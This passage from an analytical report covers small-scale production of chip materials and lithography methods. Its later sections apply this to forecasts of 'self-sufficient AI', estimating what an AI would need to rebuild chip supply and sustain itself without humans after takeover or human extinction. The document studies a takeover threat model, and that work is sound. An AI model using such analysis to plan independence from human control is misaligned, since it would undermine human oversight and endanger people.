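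The industry's history partly supports this view. Kodak developed photoresists in the 1950s, and TOK, the first Japanese producer, started work on them only in 1962. The American company Inpria, founded in 2007, became a leader in metal-oxide EUV resists, and JSR bought it in 2021. Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment, developed a resist that forms on the wafer from a vapour, so none is lost in spin coating. By September 2025 Lam's position was strong enough for JSR to sign a cross-licensing agreement with it (JSR, 2025). However, Inpria and Lam both succeeded with a new chemistry rather than by copying an established resist.

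The best recent evidence on automated experiments comes from a system for making KrF resist resin, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners announced in May 2026. *Shanghai AI Lab, Partners Develop Key Chipmaking Material* (Dou, 2026) reports that an AI model plans the experiments and predicts the results, and that the system runs several reactors automatically. Keeping people away from the reactors also keeps out oxygen, moisture and metals. TrendForce's *Joint Team Led by Shanghai AI Lab Cracks Stable Production Challenge* (2026) reports that batches became much more consistent. The materials company Hengkun has used the resin to make a resist that met its main performance targets, and customers were to test the resist next.

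This matters because consistency supposedly depends on experience more than any other part of the work does. But the announcement gives no figures for chain length, metals or defects, and a chip factory is a harder test than a laboratory.

Computer simulation can't yet replace experiments for EUV resists. *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026) explains that adding heavy atoms such as iodine helps a resist absorb more light, but that the standard calculation method doesn't model the process accurately. The paper proposes a workflow for designing resists with less blur, but the designs would still need testing on real films.

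A fab that makes its own resist could run such tests quickly, whereas an outside supplier has to wait for a customer to run them. If the reference fab set aside 5% of its wafers, it could try 600 recipes a year, with dozens of doses on each wafer. It could also strip and reuse the wafers.

Published chemistry and patient testing are probably enough to make novolac resists. KrF resists would take longer, but a fab with its own exposure machine and no other supplier would learn faster than China's market share suggests. That share partly reflects the caution of fabs that can still import. The case that know-how is slow and difficult to acquire is much stronger for EUV resists, because few machines are available for testing and random variation leaves little room for error.

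### Simple resists to fall back on

A small fab can avoid most of these problems by printing larger features. Novolac resists reach about 300 nm with i-line light, and fabs still use them for more than half of the layers at the 130 to 90 nm nodes. They are also fast enough that one exposure machine could handle the reference fab's output. A chip with ten layers would require 10,000 exposures a month there, or 14 an hour.

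Making the resin takes ordinary equipment. The producer heats cresol and formaldehyde with a little acid, then distils off the water and leftover cresol. The DNQ compound takes more steps, but the fab needs only 10 to 20 kg of it a year. An even older option, a negative resist made from modified rubber, swells in the developer, so it suits features of about 2 micrometres or more.

PMMA, the plastic in acrylic glass, is simpler still. It needs only a solvent, because a beam of electrons cuts its chains into shorter pieces that dissolve more easily. It can print features about 10 nm wide, smaller than an EUV machine prints in one exposure, but it is extremely slow. The writing time is:

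t = D × A / I

Here D is the dose, A is the exposed area, and I is the beam current. At 300 microcoulombs per square centimetre and 100 nanoamperes, exposing a fifth of a 200 mm wafer takes 2.2 days. The reference fab would need more than 700 machines to print ten layers on all its wafers this way.

PMMA is much more useful for making masks. Exposing a fifth of the area of a 10 cm square pattern takes about 17 hours, so one machine could write a set of ten masks in a week. The fab could then use those masks to print thousands of wafers with novolac resist.

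## What small-scale production implies for an AI rebuilding chip supply

Most chip materials can be made pure enough in plants far smaller than today's. This bears on whether AI systems could one day survive without humans. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone to forecast. She defines it as AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain them, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died.

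### The forecasts

Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. She ties the milestone to human extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would soon lose its own power and hardware. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated Cotra, gives the milestone less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

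Lee's argument rests on how many different things an economy makes. If a mine in Chile supplies one resource, someone has to be there to do the 1% of the work that machines can't. He thinks tasks like this require tens of millions of people. *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans* similarly argues that an AI without people would need a long time to build what it needs, because it would have to run every step from mining to final assembly.

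Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing from the same broad training. An AI facing an unfamiliar task could read the textbooks, do it badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Their interviewer, Clara Collier, objected that a company can earn a lot by training AI to run a fab but has less reason to train it to make the many inputs further up the supply chain. Tri Chemical Laboratories alone handles about 2,000 products, and few developers would train a robot for any one of them. If AI learns this work, it will probably do so through general skill rather than training specific to each product.

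### Simpler methods in place of cheaper ones

Some writers on AI risk answer that today's supply chain is a poor guide to what chipmaking requires, because companies choose methods that are cheap at large scale and an AI that didn't care about cost could choose simpler ones. Their usual example is electron-beam lithography, which needs no EUV light, but *The future of lithography* considers it so slow that the chips would be prohibitively expensive.

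The reference fab would need 700 or more single-beam machines, which is impractical for a company but possible for an AI with plenty of robots. The American company SecureFoundry is trying to avoid needing so many machines by putting 65,000 beams in one, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SecureFoundry aims to redefine chipmaking with Hyper Beam Array (HBA) Lithography System*. Dallas Innovates reports that the machine suits nodes from 22 to 65 nm.

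Assuming each beam carried 1 nanoampere, the machine would deliver 650 times the current used in the earlier estimate. Each exposure would take about five minutes instead of 2.2 days, and one or two machines could serve the reference fab. But steering 65,000 beams separately takes a lot of fast electronics, so the machine can't be built without chips. An AI starting with little would have to begin with the slow version.

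The materials offer better examples of substitution. Engineers have evaporated aluminium instead of using sputtering targets, neutralised silicon tetrachloride instead of recycling it, and grown oxide in a furnace instead of using hafnium precursors.

Critics reply that precision may fall with each rebuilt generation, because a robot made from salvaged parts would build a slightly worse robot while wearing out itself. This is a serious problem for machinery, but careful work can also raise precision. For example, machinists can scrape three metal plates against one another in turn until all three are flatter than the tools they started with.

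The reply is weaker for purity, because a plant can make silicon far purer than anything it was built from. The purity of a distillation column's output depends mainly on the column's number of stages and how cleanly it runs. Wacker went from 7N rods to the much purer silicon that chips now need without a purer supply to copy.

### What one small fab needs

The table compares these arguments with the reference fab's needs, using estimates and records from the earlier sections. The costs are the least certain.

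| Material | Reference fab, per year | Smallest demonstrated production | Rough cost penalty | Hardest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 1.5 tonnes | 0.53 tonnes a year (Wacker, 1959) | 3 times at 25 tonnes, perhaps 14 times at 1.5 | Removing boron and phosphorus |
| Single crystals | About 20 crystals | One crystal at a time | Machine idle for about 50 weeks | Operators' skill |
| Nitrogen | 1,700 tonnes | 11 tonnes a year (smallest adsorption units) | Small; equipment costs about $7.50 a wafer | Removing the last oxygen |
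| Argon | 6.4 tonnes | No small plant on record | Unknown; reuse is probably cheaper | Separating it from oxygen |
| Wet chemicals | 140 tonnes | About 1 litre a day per still | $8 a wafer for stills for three acids, plus labour | Keeping the liquid clean afterwards |
| Fluorine compounds | 430 kg | 1.2 tonnes of fluorine a year (one generator) | Unknown | Containing fluorine and hydrogen fluoride |
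| Metals for sputtering | 20 kg | 3.5 kg batches of 6N copper | Presses and instruments idle most of the year | Rolling plates with small, even grains |
| Precursors | 43 kg of TEOS, about 0.1 kg of each ALD compound | 12 g batches | High per kilogram, low per wafer | Handling compounds that ignite in air |
| Photoresist | 300 litres | Laboratory batches | Unknown; market price is about $9 a wafer | Making every batch behave the same |

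For every material except argon, people have already run small-scale production at volumes close to or below what the fab needs. The price per kilogram also matters little. At market prices, polysilicon, wet chemicals and photoresist together cost about $20 a wafer. If all three cost ten times as much, the fab would pay about $2.3 million a year for them.

Labour would cost far more. An aluminium-wired chip at the 180 nm node needs at least 25 separately purified materials, even without counting water:

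- four bulk gases
- polysilicon and the crystals grown from it
- silane, ammonia and two dopant gases
- five acids and hydrogen peroxide
- developer and solvent
- three metals
- tungsten hexafluoride and TEOS
- the resin and light-sensitive compound in the resist.

The suppliers would need about 210 employees to keep two people on duty at each plant day and night. At an assumed $100,000 per employee, labour would cost $21 million a year, or $1,750 a wafer. Two is a small crew, since the scaling rule for labour gives three or four people for a 1.5-tonne polysilicon plant.

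One crew could make several of the smaller products in turn, as precursor companies do. A year's supply takes a few weeks of work for sputtering metal and a few batches for an ALD precursor. Only nitrogen, silicon and the wet chemicals clearly need attention all year.

### Shared inputs and single failures

The 25 materials depend on a much shorter list of common inputs. Producers use chlorine to make trichlorosilane, hydrochloric acid, titanium and TEOS, and fluorine to make hydrofluoric acid, etching gases and tungsten hexafluoride. Crystal growers need quartz crucibles and graphite heaters, acid stills need quartz or fluoropolymer, and every plant needs an instrument that can measure impurities in parts per billion. Metkem made good silicon but struggled to get crucibles, heaters and saw blades.

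Sharing facilities between materials reduces the number of plants, but one failure can then stop production of several materials. Chlorine is fairly easy to make from salt and electricity. Measuring purity is harder, because a mass spectrometer needs vacuum pumps, fast electronics and reference samples of known composition. An AI that lost its last working spectrometer might have to judge purity by simpler electrical tests or by the yield of finished chips.

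Globaia maps the wider supply chain for AI as 109 stages linked by 213 dependencies. At 32 of the stages, one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Rene Haas, head of the chip designer Arm, told Fortune (2025) that the industry has "many single points of failure". Globaia's counts measure how concentrated the industry is, not how hard each stage would be to rebuild. For example, four Japanese companies dominate advanced photoresists, but making novolac resist requires only ordinary chemical equipment.

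The arithmetic still supports Lee's argument. If each of 25 materials had a 95% chance of being ready on time, and the chances were independent, all 25 would be ready only 28% of the time. At 99% each, the chance rises to 78%. The same arithmetic applies to interruptions once the plants are running, but small quantities help there because they are easy to store. A year's stock of metals would fit in a cupboard, so a broken furnace needn't stop the fab. Nitrogen is the main exception, because the fab uses nearly five tonnes a day.

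Building the plants in parallel would take as long as building the slowest one. If that is the polysilicon plant and its process is already developed, this would probably take one to two years. But Metkem and Wacker's silicon department both relied on established chemical businesses, so neither is an example of a small plant that started alone.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. His reason is that thousands of people in the industry know which settings each machine needs and what goes wrong without them. The Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes tens of thousands of scientists and engineers behind a single AI chip, in fields from geology to subatomic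 physics.

The blogger dnhkng concludes in *The Silicon Leash* that even a superintelligent AI would depend on people for at least 10 to 20 years. The main evidence is that TSMC and Samsung get very different results from the same lithography machines. At the 5 nm node, by the blog's second-hand figures, at least 80% of TSMC's chips worked, compared with less than half of Samsung's. Even with willing teachers, TSMC's American engineers train in Taiwan for 12 to 18 months.

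This is good evidence that know-how matters, but the yields don't show that an AI would stay dependent for a decade. A fab with a 50% yield loses customers to one with 90%, but it still makes more than half as many working chips from the same wafers. An AI with no competitors could accept that. dnhkng also argues that chemical suppliers would close if demand fell below their "minimum viable scale". That limit is commercial, and an AI could keep a plant running at a loss.

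Industries can lose know-how when they stop making things. Contrary Research's *Building an American TSMC* quotes Andy Grove, a former head of Intel, who said in 2010 that moving production abroad had broken "the chain of experience". Building that experience can take 15 to 20 years, as it did for South Dakota's germanium and Xuzhou B&C's photoresists. But Metkem went from its first reactor to good silicon in about six years.

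Cotra gives two reasons why AI might do better. Companies may have trained AI on much of this knowledge before it has to work alone, because automating the work is profitable. Later systems may also learn much faster from experiments. Small equipment helps with experiments because a failed run wastes little. A hundred copies of Metkem's first reactor, each completing one run a day, could complete more than 35,000 runs in a year and would deposit less than four tonnes of silicon.

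Many experiments take much longer than a day. A wafer can spend months in a fab, and advanced chips take the longest because they go through the most steps. A fault in the gate oxide may appear only after years of use. More intelligence would help an AI choose better tests and learn more from each one, but it wouldn't make furnaces heat wafers faster or parts age sooner.

### What the chips would be worth

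Chips made at older nodes do far less computing. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and uses 700 watts. It has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm² of silicon, or about 98 million per square millimetre. Intel's Pentium III, a general-purpose processor made at the 180 nm node, had 28 million transistors on 106 mm², or 0.27 million per square millimetre. At 1 GHz it could perform at most 4 billion 32-bit operations a second and used about 30 watts.

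A chip designed for AI would do much better than a Pentium III at the same node. The energy of one operation is roughly proportional to:

E ∝ L × V²

Here L is the length of the circuit's features and V is its voltage. The H100 has about 370 times as many transistors per square millimetre as a 180 nm chip, so the 180 nm chip's features are about 19 times as long. The 180 nm chip also runs at 1.8 volts instead of about 0.8, which multiplies the energy by another five. It therefore uses about 100 times as much energy per operation.

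The older chip also needs 370 times the silicon area for the same circuit, and it runs about seven times slower at 250 MHz, a typical speed for graphics chips of that generation. Matching one H100 therefore takes about 2,600 times its silicon area, or about 100 wafers if two-thirds of each 200 mm wafer ends up as working chips. The table repeats the estimate for 65 nm, using the density and speed of Nvidia's 2008 graphics chips.

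| Chip | Operations per second per watt | 200 mm wafers to match one H100 | Power to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III, 180 nm | 0.13 billion | 1,200 | 7.4 MW |
| Hypothetical AI chip, 180 nm | 14 billion | 100 | 70 kW |
| Hypothetical AI chip, 65 nm | 120 billion | 5 | 8 kW |
| H100 | 1,400 billion | 0.04 | 0.7 kW |

The two middle rows could be wrong by a factor of three or more. They also leave out the extra time and energy needed to move data between chips. At 180 nm, about 20,000 small chips would have to share the work of one H100. Newer AI chips widen the gap. Nvidia's B200, for example, draws 1,000 watts and does about 2.3 times as much work as the H100.

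Memory is less of a problem. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, which would take about 2,500 of the 256-megabit chips of the 180 nm period, or 13 wafers. With the 100 wafers of logic, the total is about 113 wafers per H100, so the reference fab could match about 100 H100s with a year's output. A leading fab could make that many H100s from two or three 300 mm wafers.

Running those chips would take about 7 MW, more than ten times the fab's own electricity use. Silicon solar panels produce about 18% of their peak output on average and contain about 2 g of silicon per peak watt, so supplying 7 MW from them would take nearly 80 tonnes of silicon. That is over 50 times what the fab uses in a year, though solar-grade silicon would be pure enough. An AI using old chips might therefore need a polysilicon plant larger than Metkem's after all, unless it had another source of power.

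Purer materials are very valuable because smaller chip features require them. Going from 180 to 65 nm cuts the silicon needed for the same computing about twentyfold and the power about eightfold. Water and liquid chemicals have to be five to ten times cleaner at 65 nm, but small stills already reach that purity for nitric and hydrofluoric acid. Lithography and the larger number of process steps would probably be harder to manage than purity.

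How much the computing penalty matters depends on how much computing an AI needs. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) suggests one possible assumption, that an AI able to replace a remote employee runs on one H100. At 180 nm, the reference fab would then make enough chips each year to run about 100 more AI workers. If the chips lasted ten years, the fab could sustain about 1,000 AI workers, and 50 of them, or 5%, would fill the jobs at its material suppliers.

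The rest would have to run the fab, the mines, the power supply and the factories that make robots and tools. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Replacing even 10 million of them with such workers would take 10,000 reference fabs at 180 nm, which would use 15,000 tonnes of polysilicon a year. At that scale, an AI would build large plants for the same reasons companies do.

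A more efficient AI would greatly change these numbers. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes "brain in a box in a basement" scenarios, in which a superintelligent system needs very little computing power. If each AI worker needed a thousandth of an H100, one reference fab could sustain a million AI workers, and robots would become the scarcer resource.

### How fast a small start could grow

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that once AI can do all physical work, the number of robots might at first double in about a year. One of its two methods compares the value that American factories add in a year with the value of their equipment, which gives a doubling time of about two years. Forethought shortens this because AI would run the factories better. The other method calculates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. The simple calculation gives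 five months, and allowing for new factories and cheaper AI labour raises this to about a year. The appendix containing these estimates also gives the doubling time as "a few years" elsewhere.

Neither method includes ultra-pure inputs. Both work in dollars, so they count a gram of precursor only by its price, even if a factory can't run without it. Forethought says it ignores resource constraints for simplicity and warns that one slow-growing kind of equipment could hold back the rest. The chip industry already has this problem. Epoch AI notes that output of AI chips grows only as fast as the slowest step in their production.

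If the reference fab and all its suppliers doubled in size every year, the disadvantages of small size would soon shrink. After four years, the fab would need 24 tonnes of polysilicon a year, about what Metkem made, and after ten years it would need 1,500 tonnes. After about 13 years, its output at 180 nm would pass the equivalent of a million H100s a year. But if a plant takes two years to build, it has to be four times the size of the one operating when construction starts. The AI would have to keep designing equipment larger than any it had tried, or add identical units and accept the higher cost.

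Power might grow faster than chips. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in a matter of weeks. Epoch AI knows of no other public attempt to work out how quickly AI could build a particular technology. If Binder is right, an AI could make up for inefficient chips with more electricity, and the number of wafers would limit it more than power would.

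### Inherited industry or a bare start

An AI that took over working plants and warehouses would have little need for small plants at first. The world's producers ship enough wafer area in a day to supply the reference fab for 60 years, and a week of the world's chip-grade polysilicon supply would last the fab more than 400 years. Metals and argon also keep for decades, and existing solar panels should work for 25 years or more.

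Materials with short shelf lives would run out first, chiefly photoresists, hydrogen peroxide and the purest acids. An inheriting AI would therefore need to learn to produce photoresists and wet chemicals long before it needed a new source of silicon. It would also have to keep nitrogen production running without a break.

Existing AI chips would be even more valuable to inherit. If an AI took over a million H100s and 5% failed each year, replacing the failed chips would take about 500 reference fabs working at 180 nm. Keeping one leading fab running would help far more than building many simple ones, but that fab would need EUV resists, extremely clean chemicals and the expertise that Lee describes. Cotra's forecast is most convincing in this case. It has AI running much of the industry before it must manage alone, and AI companies buying or building the parts that are slow to automate.

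An AI starting with little would have salvaged chips and a few robots, and would have to make chlorine, acids, pure water and silicon before it could make a transistor. Its first chips might have features of several micrometres and be useful only for controlling pumps and furnaces. It would still have to run on the salvaged chips until it could make finer features, so the time it had would depend on how many of those chips it could find and how long they lasted.
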